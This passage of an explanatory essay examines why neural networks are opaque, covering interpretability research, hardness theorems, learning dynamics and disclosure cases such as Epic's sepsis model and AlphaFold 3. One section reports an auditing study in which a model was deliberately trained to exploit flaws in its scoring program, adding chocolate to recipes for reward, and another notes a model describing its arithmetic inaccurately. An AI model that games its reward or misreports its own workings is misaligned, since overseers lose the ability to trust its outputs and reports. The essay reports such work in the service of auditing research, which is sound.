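It was also unclear how hundreds of unreliable neurons produce a reliable answer. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler network with 512 neurons that adds modulo 23. They found that each neuron settles on one frequency and gives a noisy signal, but the neurons sharing a frequency are spread evenly around the circle, so their errors cancel out. They also explained how each neuron gets its frequency. Its random starting weights contain all the frequencies, and the one that starts strongest and best aligned grows much faster than the others. Their proofs mostly concern a simplified type of neuron, but they saw the same patterns in experiments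 with a standard one.

Researchers now broadly agree about the circles and frequencies, but four years after Power's group reported the puzzle, they were still arguing about how the network combines them. This was about as easy a case as anyone could hope for, because the network did one thing, everyone knew the right answers, and mathematicians had understood the relevant trigonometry for centuries. The researchers could recognise the network's method because they already had the concepts to describe it, just as the particle physicists already had the concept of mass.

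### Why a bigger model can make fewer mistakes

Other puzzles concern training in general, and researchers have explained some of them without examining the inside of any particular network. The best known is double descent. Statistics textbooks taught that a model with too few parameters misses real patterns and one with too many fits the noise in its training data, so error on new data should fall and then rise as a model grows. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and his colleagues drew attention to cases where the error fell, rose, and then fell again. Others had noticed this earlier, but it now mattered more because developers were building networks with far more parameters than the textbooks would have recommended.

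The error peaks near the point where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. Fitting a curve to ten slightly inaccurate measurements illustrates why. If the curve has ten adjustable numbers, it can pass through all ten points in only one way, and it may have to swing wildly between them. Increasing the adjustable numbers to a thousand allows infinitely many curves through the same points, many of them fairly smooth. If the training method tends to produce smooth curves, the larger model will make better predictions.

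Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, because it favours simple solutions without ruling out complicated ones. He shows that simple linear models also produce double descent, so it isn't peculiar to neural networks. He also argues that a theory from well before the deep-learning boom can account for it. One version of the theory states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

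R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ × √[(log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here R(h) is the model's expected error on new data, R̂(h) is its error on the training data, Δ is the range of possible errors, and n is the number of training examples. P(h) is a probability we give the model before seeing the data, and it is higher for simpler models. We can base P(h) on how far a computer can compress the model, in which case log(1/P(h)) is about 0.69 times the compressed size in bits.

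Suppose a classifier trained on a million examples compresses to 100,000 bits. The formula then guarantees, with 99% confidence, that its error rate on new data is at most about 19 percentage points higher than on the training data. If it compresses to 10,000 bits, the gap is at most about 6 points. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so a huge model can have a good guarantee if it compresses well. But the formula alone doesn't explain why training so often produces such models.

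Double descent has a complete explanation only for fairly simple models. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that theorists can derive the curve rigorously for linear regression and a few related methods, but that a full theory "remains elusive".

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) question whether double descent deserved so much attention. They point out that it appears when researchers measure a model's complexity by counting parameters, which may be a poor measure, and that the usual techniques for preventing overfitting tend to remove it. This may be why it is generally absent from studies of how language models improve with size. They have similar doubts about grokking, which researchers have mostly seen on small, artificial datasets. They don't think the work was wasted,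 since odd cases can expose faults in a general theory, but they object to treating each one as a separate puzzle.

This criticism is fair, and it limits what we can conclude from the two success stories about the models people use. Still, double descent is a good example of non-intuitiveness fading. The curve looked strange because experts expected larger models to overfit, and it looks less strange now that they know better what to expect. This progress is in understanding how networks learn rather than what any particular network has learned.

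### Is there a science of deep learning yet?

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that results like these are beginning to form a proper theory, which they call learning mechanics. They compare it with the gas law in physics, which accurately relates the pressure, volume and temperature of the gas in a balloon even though nobody can track every molecule. Similarly, they hope to predict overall features of training, such as how quickly the error falls, without following every weight.

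Several kinds of evidence suggest that neural networks are better understood than they were. Theorists can solve the equations of training exactly for some simplified networks, and the solutions resemble what happens in real ones. For example, a network made only of linear layers learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later, and ordinary networks also tend to learn simple things before complicated ones. Networks also become easier to analyse if theorists treat them as infinitely wide. Such a network either barely changes its internal features during training or reorganises them to suit the data, depending on how large its output is at the start, and researchers have seen both behaviours in networks of ordinary size. Simple empirical laws also describe how the error falls as developers add data and computing power.

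Simon and colleagues write that the main obstacle is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". They mean that nothing about training is hidden, since researchers can record every weight at every step. Price and Rai count complexity as a source of opacity, so the disagreement is mostly about words. But the observation explains why researchers are hopeful. They can read the laws of training in the program and don't have to infer them from experiments, as physicists do with the laws of nature.

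The paper describes current understanding as primitive and says that developers still find most of their methods by trial and error. Nguyen (2026) takes a similar view in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. He accepts that the empirical laws let developers forecast a model's final loss before training it, and that the theory of very wide networks helps them choose settings for large models from experiments on small ones. But he notes that no existing theory can predict when a network will stay reliable on unfamiliar data, which is what a doctor or a pharmacologist would most like to know.

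A mature learning mechanics would also leave many questions about individual models unanswered, just as the gas law can't be used to locate a particular molecule. It might predict how much the breakfast model would improve with twice as many patients, but it would not explain why the model recommended 20 milligrams for one of them. Simon and colleagues leave such questions to mechanistic interpretability, which they hope will be the biology of deep learning while their theory is its physics.

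### Features and circuits in language models

Researchers have made some progress in understanding even models that haven't changed for years. One is GPT-2, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A large language model is a network that predicts the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, in a text. In 2022, Kevin Wang and his colleagues explained how the smallest version of GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", mainly to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which move information from one word to another. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining one. The weights were the same as in 2019, so the fixed model clearly became less opaque, though only for one type of sentence.

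Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Since 2023, researchers have tried to address this problem with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent the first network's activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Researchers call these items features and label each one by looking at the text that activates it.

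In 2024 a team at Anthropic used this method on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, with lists of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers forced it to be very active, the model described itself as the bridge. This was the same kind of test that Nanda's group used on the adding network, and it showed that the feature affected the model's answers, not just accompanied them.

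In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers published a method called circuit tracing for finding out how features combine. It replaces part of the model with a more readable substitute built from features, then diagrams which features influence which others for a given prompt. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

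The researchers also looked at ordinary addition. For 36 + 59, they found one path that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that worked out that 6 + 9 ends in 5, which together gave 95. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which did not match the calculation they had found.

Finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10, so circles could help with ordinary addition too, and at least one language model apparently uses them. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model whose weights Meta has published. They found that it adds using circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. It uses the same mechanism for months, weekdays and hours, instead of having a separate clock for each. If someone asks which month comes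 six months after August, it presumably adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The tiny adding network was therefore a useful guide to something in a far larger model, which partly answers the complaint that such toy examples lead nowhere.

In October 2025, Wes Gurnee and his colleagues at Anthropic described related geometry in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model can continue text that has a fixed line length, which requires detecting when the next word won't fit. They found that it represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve, and that some attention heads rotate this curve to compare the position with the line length. They could also disrupt the count by inserting certain characters, much as an optical illusion misleads the eye.

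### How much of a model do these methods explain?

These results are striking, but the researchers chose examples where the method worked. Anthropic's team reported that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Analyzing even a short prompt took hours of human work, and the method didn't explain why attention heads attend to one word instead of another.

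Researchers can also test an account of a model by substituting it for the original and seeing how well it predicts the model's behaviour. In a research model with 18 layers, Anthropic's best substitute chose the same next token as the original about half the time. OpenAI did a similar test in 2024 with a list of 16 million features for GPT-4. When they passed the model's activity through the list, its performance fell to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power. The features evidently left out much of what made GPT-4 better than its predecessors. In the adding network, by comparison, keeping only the parts that the researchers understood improved the results.

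Some later studies questioned whether models really contain the features that sparse autoencoders find. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values, and in one case only about 30% of the features matched. Thomas Heap and his colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to untrained transformers with random weights. By a standard automated measure, the features seemed about as interpretable as those from trained models. A similar check had earlier shown that some saliency maps changed little when a model's weights were scrambled. Neither study shows that every feature is an illusion, and the Golden Gate experiment is hard to explain if they all are. But a feature with a sensible label may reflect patterns in the text, or the way the autoencoder divides up the model's activity, rather than the steps of the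 model's calculation.

Nguyen worries more generally that several explanations may fit the same behaviour of a network equally well, and that researchers often propose them after the fact. The argument over clocks and pizzas is a small example, and language models leave far more room for such disagreements. Some researchers have also offered proofs that certain kinds of explanation are infeasible.

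Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda of the grokking study, tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The team compared detectors built from the autoencoders' features with a linear probe, a much older technique that looks for a single direction in the model's raw activity separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. The linear probe worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt it hadn't seen in training, where the feature-based detectors did noticeably worse. The team published these results in March 2025 and announced that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

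Later that year, the team went further and moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It now preferred to start from a specific problem, such as finding out why a model had behaved badly, and to use the simplest method that made measurable progress on it. This was a significant change for a group whose leader had once reverse-engineered a network almost completely. The change doesn't show that full understanding is impossible, and other researchers still pursue it. But a probe can detect harmful prompts without anyone learning how the model recognises them, so the team can succeed at its new aim and still leave much of the model unexplained.

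One way to test these more modest aims is to plant a fault in a model and ask people to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers. For instance, the model tended to add chocolate to recipes even where it didn't belong, because it had learned that the program gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Four teams had three days to discover what was wrong, without being told what kind of fault to look for. Three succeeded, partly by using features from a sparse autoencoder. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed.

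The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and searching the data helped them, so their success wasn't due to features alone. They also knew there was something to find. A company checking a new model doesn't know whether there is, so if it finds nothing, it can't easily tell whether the model is sound or the search was inadequate.

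## Is some opacity permanent?

Researchers can explain only a small part of what a large language model does, and some philosophers and computer scientists think science will never explain all of it. They may be right, but even if nobody ever understands a model fully, researchers may still come to understand it better than they do today.

### Too many steps to check

Humphreys argued that large computations are essentially opaque to humans because no person or group can go through every step. Philosophers had already disagreed about such a case in mathematics, the proof of the four-colour theorem.

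The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border always have different colours. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) traces the question to 1852, when Francis Guthrie was colouring the counties on a map. According to Quanta Magazine (2023), mathematicians accepted an incorrect proof by the barrister Alfred Kempe for over a decade after 1879. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using more than 1,000 hours of computer time, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*.

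Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, describe the structure of the proof, which is roughly this:

1. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them.
2. This map must contain at least one of a certain set of arrangements of regions.
3. Every arrangement in the set is reducible, which means that if a map containing it needed five colours, some smaller map would need five too.
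4. The smallest map is therefore not the smallest. This is a contradiction, so no map needs five colours.

Kempe thought four arrangements were enough. The 1976 proof needed more than a thousand, and a computer had to show that they were reducible. Appel and Haken acknowledged that nobody can check the proof without a computer. Appel recalled that at an early presentation, people over forty couldn't believe that a proof by computer was correct, while people under forty couldn't believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was.

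In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the proof was of a new kind because it wasn't surveyable, meaning that no mathematician could go through and check it. He thought mathematicians believed the theorem partly because they trusted a machine, much as a chemist trusts an instrument, and had in effect filled a gap in the proof with an experiment. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. If a brilliant mathematician writes a proof that others can't follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense. As Beisbart notes, Teller thought the two mathematicians had surveyed every case and had simply used a computer to do it.

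They disagreed partly because "survey" is ambiguous. Secco and Pereira borrow a distinction between local surveyability, the ability to check each step, and global surveyability, the ability to see why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. An unaided person can't check every step of the four-colour proof but can see why the steps would be enough. A proof that can be checked by hand can also be wrong, as Kempe's was.

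Beisbart's dilemma for Humphreys was that people can know the large steps of a computation, while the tiny ones may not be relevant. A person can know all four numbered steps, which are large, but the tiny steps are relevant here because a single arrangement that wasn't reducible would leave a gap in the proof. So the dilemma doesn't fully answer Humphreys. A better reply is that he describes a difficulty in checking a result, and people can often understand why a result holds without checking every step. Beisbart makes a related point about simulations. Scientists can describe a climate simulation as electric currents, as arithmetic or as a changing climate. If they could reason reliably about the simulated climate, the simulation would no longer be opaque to them, even if the arithmetic remained too long to follow.

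With neural networks, the main problem may be that we don't know the method they follow, rather than the number of steps. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, point out that the two mathematicians could say what their program was doing at any moment, because it followed the method they would have used themselves. A neural network trained to judge the same cases might never make a mistake, but nobody could say how it judged them. We would have no equivalent of the four numbered steps. Nanda's group found such an equivalent for the adding network, so one can exist even when nobody wrote it down in advance.

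### Questions that take too long to answer

Suppose a bank's neural network turns down a loan application, and the applicant asks for the smallest number of facts about him that would have to change for it to approve the loan. In 2020 Pablo Barceló and his colleagues proved that this question is NP-hard for networks with several layers and yes-or-no inputs. This means that any method that always answered it quickly could also be used to quickly solve many scheduling, packing and logic problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

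The question is hard because a network can encode a puzzle. Imagine a host choosing among 300 guests, with rules such as "invite Ann or Bob" and "don't invite both Bob and Carol". A programmer can easily build a network in which each rule has its own unit to check it and a final unit outputs yes only if the guest list satisfies every rule. Suppose the network outputs no for an empty list. To find out how few changes would turn that no into a yes, someone has to find an acceptable guest list or show that there isn't one, and there are about 10^90 possible lists. The question is easy for a model with a single unit, which adds up its weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, because we can change the most influential inputs first.

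Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham later proved similar results about circuits. They showed that many questions about which parts of a network are responsible for its behaviour are intractable in general, and that some are intractable even to answer approximately.

These theorems concern the worst case. If computer scientists are right about NP-hard problems, no fast method works for every possible network, including networks built to encode guest lists. But the networks people train may be easier. The theorems also describe how the work grows as networks get larger, so they don't apply to any single network. Logic puzzles like the guest-list one are just as hard in the worst case, yet engineers routinely use software to solve ones with far more than 300 unknowns.

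Researchers can also settle for an easier question. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compares the number of tests needed to find different kinds of circuit. The number grows only with the logarithm of the network's size for a circuit with at least one part it can't do without, but with the square of the size for a circuit that fails if any single part is removed. For a network of 1,000 parts, that means about ten tests for the first kind and up to a million for the second, while trying every possible circuit would take 2^1000.

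Neither kind of circuit is necessarily the smallest, but both can be informative. Hadad's group also used software that proves a circuit matches the network over a whole range of inputs, not just a sample. Circuits they found by the usual sampling methods stopped matching the network after minute changes to an image. But these proofs take a lot of computing, and the group tried them on image-recognition networks that are tiny compared with a language model.

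### More than one right answer

Nguyen's worry that several explanations may fit a network equally well applies even to a tiny one. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1. The network has six parts, which compute the following:

| Part | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | y |
| 2 | x |
| 3 | x |
| 4 | x + y |
| 5 | x + y |
| 6 | 0 |

The network adds the six results modulo 2. The total is 4x + 3y, which leaves the same remainder as y, so the network always outputs y.

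One explanation is that part 1 copies y and the other parts cancel out. Another is that part 4 adds x to y, part 2 removes the x again, and the other parts cancel out. Both are correct. Switching parts off one at a time doesn't help us choose between them, because removing any of the first five changes the output. Five circuits give the right answer and need all their parts to do so: part 1 alone, or either of parts 2 and 3 together with either of parts 4 and 5. Researchers usually prefer the smallest circuit, but only because it is easier to understand.

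In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in small networks they had trained. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and several interpretations could fit a single circuit. The problem affects language models too. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers can get different circuits for the same behaviour depending on how they do the analysis. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), one widely used method gives markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts.

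A circuit can also reproduce a model's behaviour and still mislead. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that existing methods, when tested on a mixture of two tasks that a model handles differently, returned a single circuit that combined the two. It proposes sorting the examples into groups that the model seems to process similarly, then looking for a circuit in each group.

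Anyone who knows all five circuits and why they agree still understands the six-part network completely. Having several explanations is a problem mainly when researchers find one and assume it is the only one, an easy mistake in a large network where nobody can list the alternatives. If two explanations predict different results for some input or change to the network, researchers can test them against each other. If they predict the same result for every possible test, it isn't clear that choosing between them would add to anyone's understanding.

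### Watching a network learn

Price and Rai want developers to disclose how they trained a model. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that even complete access to the training process isn't enough to explain why it produced this model rather than another. Developers can repeat the process exactly, but they often can't predict even roughly what changing it will do. Stein and Raidl call this learning opacity and trace it to three properties that training shares with complex natural systems.

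One is sensitivity to the starting point. They illustrate it with a formula that biologists use for animal populations, in which the next value is 4 × x × (1 − x). If x starts at 0.51, it reaches about 0.530 after ten rounds, but if it starts at 0.52, it reaches about 0.996. Something similar happens in training. In 2015, Kaiming He and his colleagues found that a network learned to classify images when they drew its starting weights from one random distribution, but failed to learn when they used another that differed in a single setting.

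Feedback also makes training hard to follow, because the change in each weight depends on the other weights, which are changing too. In a network with just two weights, a and b, whose product should be 1, the usual training method changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the other weight. If a starts at 2 and b at 0.1, the first step moves b twenty times as far as a, and training ends with a slightly above 2 and b slightly below 0.5. If we swap the starting values, the final values swap too, so the two networks give identical answers with different weights.

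Training is also sensitive to the data and the order in which the network sees them. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang altered one training image too slightly for people to notice, and training with that image changed the network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. In another study, a network's accuracy at classifying shapes depended on whether, and for how long, it trained on simple shapes such as squares and circles before irregular ones.

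Stein and Raidl point out that these properties are fundamental to how networks learn, so developers can't remove them without changing machine learning itself. They conclude that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible", and that hoping to reduce opacity without building interpretable algorithms from the start might be unrealistic.

They make a good case that training is complex, but a weaker one that it must stay opaque. The outcome of training may be very hard to predict but much easier to explain afterwards. Their evidence that experts can't foresee the effects of different starting weights is about today's experts, who already know more than they used to. He's group found its successful setting by calculating how signals grow or shrink as they pass through the layers, and developers now use it as standard. Feedback doesn't always prevent understanding either. In the network with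 two weights, if the training steps are small enough, a² − b² stays almost constant, so we can calculate the final weights from the starting ones.

Stein and Raidl themselves suggest looking for the right level of detail, just as the gas law describes a gas without tracking individual molecules. Researchers may learn why a network acquired a certain ability at a certain stage, even if they never learn why each of its billion weights has the value it does.

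### When there is no shorter description

Some systems may have no description much shorter than themselves. Suppose a model uses four yes-or-no facts about a patient to recommend a high or a low dose. There are 16 possible combinations, so a table of 16 answers describes the model completely. If the table has a pattern, a summary can be much shorter and nearly as accurate. "Give a low dose to anyone who drinks grapefruit juice" might be right in 14 cases out of 16. We could make it perfect by listing the two exceptions, though each would take four facts to specify.

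Now suppose someone filled in the table by tossing a coin. The best rule based on a single fact would typically be right in about 11 cases. Listing the five exceptions would take 20 facts, more than the 16 answers in the table. A short summary would therefore often be wrong, and an exact description would be no shorter than the table.

Most possible tables, like one filled in by coin tosses, have no description much shorter than the table, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long tables. If we write tables and descriptions as strings of 0s and 1s, fewer than one table in 500 has a description at least ten digits shorter than the table. If a disease worked like a coin-toss table, science could never produce a short and exact account of it.

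Scientists often accept an approximation instead. San Pedro uses the example of a pendulum, whose motion follows the equation

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

Here θ is the angle of the pendulum from the vertical, t is time, g is the strength of gravity and L is the pendulum's length. San Pedro treats this equation as one that scientists have to solve step by step on a computer. But for small angles, measured in radians, sin θ is almost the same as θ. If we replace one with the other, the solution for a pendulum released from angle θ₀ is simply

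θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t)

A student can now see that a longer pendulum swings more slowly without running a simulation, but the formula becomes less accurate as the swings get wider. At 10 degrees, θ is about 0.5% larger than sin θ, but at 60 degrees it is 21% larger.

A neural network that makes good predictions for patients it has never seen can't be entirely like the coin-toss table. There must be a pattern in the data, since nobody can predict the missing rows of a table filled in by tossing a coin. But a pattern can be too long for anyone to grasp. Even if a computer can compress the network to 100,000 binary digits, the result is as long as 12,500 characters of text and might be no more readable than a zip file.

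It is also very hard to show that a short description doesn't exist. In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin proved that mathematicians working from any fixed set of consistent axioms can't prove that any particular object's shortest description is longer than a certain limit, even though this is true of nearly all objects. So researchers who fail to find a simple account of a large network can't conclude that there isn't one.

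### When the agent changes

Essential opacity depends on the nature of the agent, so it matters what counts as the agent. Humphreys ruled out teams of people as well as individuals. Beisbart raises the possibility that the right agent is now a person together with a machine, but leaves the question open. If so, that agent did survey the four-colour proof, much as Teller said, and a computation that is essentially opaque to a person may not be opaque to the two together.

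Whether this helps the person depends on what she can do afterwards. Suppose an AI assistant examines the breakfast model and writes a page about how it chooses doses. If the pharmacologist can use that page to work out what the model will recommend when a patient gives up grapefruit, the model has become less opaque to her. Her nature hasn't changed, but she has learned something she couldn't have discovered alone. If the explanation runs to a million pages that only another program can read, she understands the model no better. San Pedro worries similarly that using expert knowledge to simplify a simulation may only move the opacity from the simulation into the expertise. An assistant that is a neural network would also add some opacity.

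She might still have good reason to believe the million pages. Duede and Davey argue that if an opaque network produces a mathematical proof, and a transparent program checks it, mathematicians can know that the theorem is true even if the proof is too long for them to read. Researchers could similarly test an assistant's explanation by using it to predict how the model will behave after they alter some of its parts. But a person can know that an explanation is correct without understanding it, as Beisbart's Susan found after checking every step of her simulation.

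A more powerful agent still faces some limits. The hardness theorems apply to computers as well as people, and a coin-toss table has no shorter description for a machine than for a pharmacologist, although the machine can store a much longer one. The level below which opacity can't fall depends on the agent, and nobody has worked out where that level lies for any large network. If pharmacologists could never explain more than nine in ten of the breakfast model's recommendations, however much they learned, the model would be essentially opaque to them. But if they can explain only one in ten today, they still have most of their possible progress to make.

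## What does less secrecy contribute?

A company can end the secrecy around a model whenever it likes, but not the model's complexity or non-intuitiveness. A law can require a company to publish a neural network, though it can't make the network easier to follow, and a government can pay for data that everyone may use. Price and Rai therefore regard secrecy as the source of opacity that policy can most easily reduce.

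They also think openness matters most when a model's outputs are non-intuitive. If a model links smoking to lung cancer, an expert can check this against what she already knows. If it links breakfast to a drug's effects, she has little to check this against except the model's own data. Competitors also find non-intuitive models hard to reconstruct, so the details of these models are likely to stay secret longest.

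### What can a company release?

Disclosure can mean several things, and each is useful for something different:

| What the company releases | What an expert can do with it | What she still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, through a website or paid service | Compare predictions with what happened to her own patients | Find out what the model learned from |
| Code for the learning algorithm | See the method and look for mistakes in it | Repeat the result, unless she has the data |
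| Training data | Look for artefacts, or train a model of her own | See what the finished model took from the data |
| A record of the training process | Repeat the training, or see when an ability appeared | Say why the finished model gives a certain answer |
| Weights | Run the model on anything, or switch off parts of it | Tell which data shaped it |

The training data are usually the most valuable item, both to experts and to the company. Price and Rai point out that the code gives a company little advantage, since some large firms give versions of theirs away. Well-labelled data cost a lot to collect and are hard to reconstruct from a finished model. Researchers once sent a few thousand queries to a fairly simple model that was available as a service, and used its answers to train a near-copy. When Price and Rai wrote, commentators doubted that this would work on more complex models,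 but in 2024 Nicholas Carlini and his colleagues used queries to recover the whole final layer of two of OpenAI's smaller language models for less than $20. But neither a near-copy nor a layer reveals what data the original was trained on, so a pharmacologist who had one still couldn't rule out an artefact.

With both data and code, an independent team can repeat an analysis to see whether it gets the same answer. Irreproducible results are a problem in biology. Price and Rai cite an estimate that American researchers spend about $28 billion a year on preclinical studies that nobody can reproduce. A stricter test uses new data, because even the beer network would perform just as well every time someone reran it on the same X-rays.

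Disclosure also lets more people build models. Price and Rai expect this to help because datasets from different populations have different biases, which may partly cancel out when researchers combine the datasets. They admit that disclosure could have the opposite effect if everyone copied the first published model instead of trying something new.

### Genes and mice

Economists have measured how much restrictions on scientific data hold back research, though not for neural networks. The best-known study concerns the human genome, which two groups raced to sequence around 2000. The publicly funded Human Genome Project put its data online immediately for anyone to use. A company called Celera let academics use its data for research but forbade them to pass it on, and commercial users had to negotiate a licence. These restrictions ended for each gene when the public project sequenced it too,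 which took two years at most.

Heidi Williams compared the two sets of genes in a 2013 paper. In 2001, about 1,700 genes were available only from Celera. By 2009, about 3% of those genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with more than 5% of the others, and scientists had published less about the Celera genes. After adjusting for other differences, Williams estimated that Celera's restrictions had reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

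The genes might have differed from the start, because the public project could have sequenced the most interesting ones first. Williams therefore also followed the same genes over time, and found that research on Celera's genes increased once they became free to use. This makes it much more likely that the restrictions had held research back.

Price and Rai cite the study in favour of disclosure, but Celera's data weren't completely secret, since academics could see them. The study is about limits on what people may do with data. In a later study with Bhaven Sampat, Williams found that patents on genes had no important effect on follow-on research. One difference is that a patent holder has to publish the invention. It may therefore matter less whether someone owns knowledge than whether others can see it and pass it on, although two studies of genes aren't enough to establish that.

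A study of research on genetically engineered mice gives similar results. In the 1990s DuPont controlled the rights to two ways of engineering mice. It limited how scientists could share the animals and claimed a stake in what they discovered. In 1998 and 1999 it agreed with the US National Institutes of Health to relax these terms for academics. Fiona Murray and her colleagues compared citations of the papers that had introduced these mice with citations of papers on mice that had never been restricted. After the agreements, citations of the papers on DuPont's mice rose, mostly from scientists and institutions that hadn't worked with those mice before, and the research covered a wider range of topics. This supports Price and Rai's hope that openness brings in new approaches.

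Both studies are about system opacity. Cheaper access to genes and mice helped scientists learn about disease, and many people can use a gene sequence for different purposes, as they can with training data. But neither study involved a predictive model, so the 20 to 30% figure is not an estimate of what scientists lose when a company keeps a neural network secret.

### A secret sepsis alarm

Outsiders can sometimes test a secret model without the company's help. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, sold a model that warned when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it, though Epic had published little about how it worked or how well it performed. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and their colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 of their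 own patients over 38,455 hospital stays.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the threshold the hospital used, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays, and 12% of those alarms were for patients who had sepsis. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. Tuning can change the number of alarms, but it can't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

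A later Michigan study suggested part of the reason. The model performed well, with an AUC of 0.87, when the researchers counted every score from a patient's stay. But the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection. The researchers suspected that the model was picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. If so, it was relying on doctors' decisions, much as Deep Patient seems to have done with diabetes tests.

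The hospital could run this test without Epic's code or training data because it had the scores and knew which patients had fallen ill. But hospitals had used the model for years before anyone published such a test, and a doctor at a small hospital with no data scientists couldn't have run one. If Epic had published its data and its own tests in detail, experts might have spotted the problem before hospitals relied on the alarms.

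### AlphaFold 3

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a complicated shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted these shapes so well that it changed the field, and the company published its code in 2021. In May 2024 it published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. The new model could also predict how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs, but the developers released no code.

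Within days of *Nature* publishing the AlphaFold3 paper, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues protested to the journal in a letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. Scientists could use the model only on a website, which allowed ten predictions a day and didn't accept new drug-like molecules, so they couldn't test one of the paper's central claims. The developers had published an outline of the program, but Wankowicz and colleagues estimated that turning it into working code would take months. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) also reported that Roland Dunbrack, one of the scientists behind the letter, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it.

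More than 1,000 scientists eventually signed, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst Limited Accessibility Stirs Outcry from Researchers*. *Nature* defended itself in an editorial. It argued that publishing work from private companies helps to spread knowledge, and that its editors may decide whether authors have to release all their code, according to ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*. By then the developers had promised to release the model to academics within six months.

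Google DeepMind kept the promise in November 2024. Academics can now download the code for running AlphaFold 3 and apply for the weights, according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia*. The release didn't include the training code, and drug companies may not use the model commercially.

Other groups had already started rebuilding the model from the published description. Chai Discovery, a company, released a similar one in September 2024, and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, along with its training code, a few days after DeepMind's release. They could do this because the paper explained the method in some detail and because most of the training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories have worked out over more than fifty years. The missing code delayed scientists by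 about six months and led to a good deal of duplicated work, but they could still learn the method.

Once researchers could run these models freely, they could also look for weaknesses. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on a protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. They changed the protein's sequence so that the pocket where ATP sits no longer contained the chemical groups that hold it in place. The models still tended to put ATP in the pocket. This suggests that their predictions were based partly on similar proteins in their training data, not on the physics of how molecules attract each other. The test made the models a little less opaque without adding to what biologists know about ATP.

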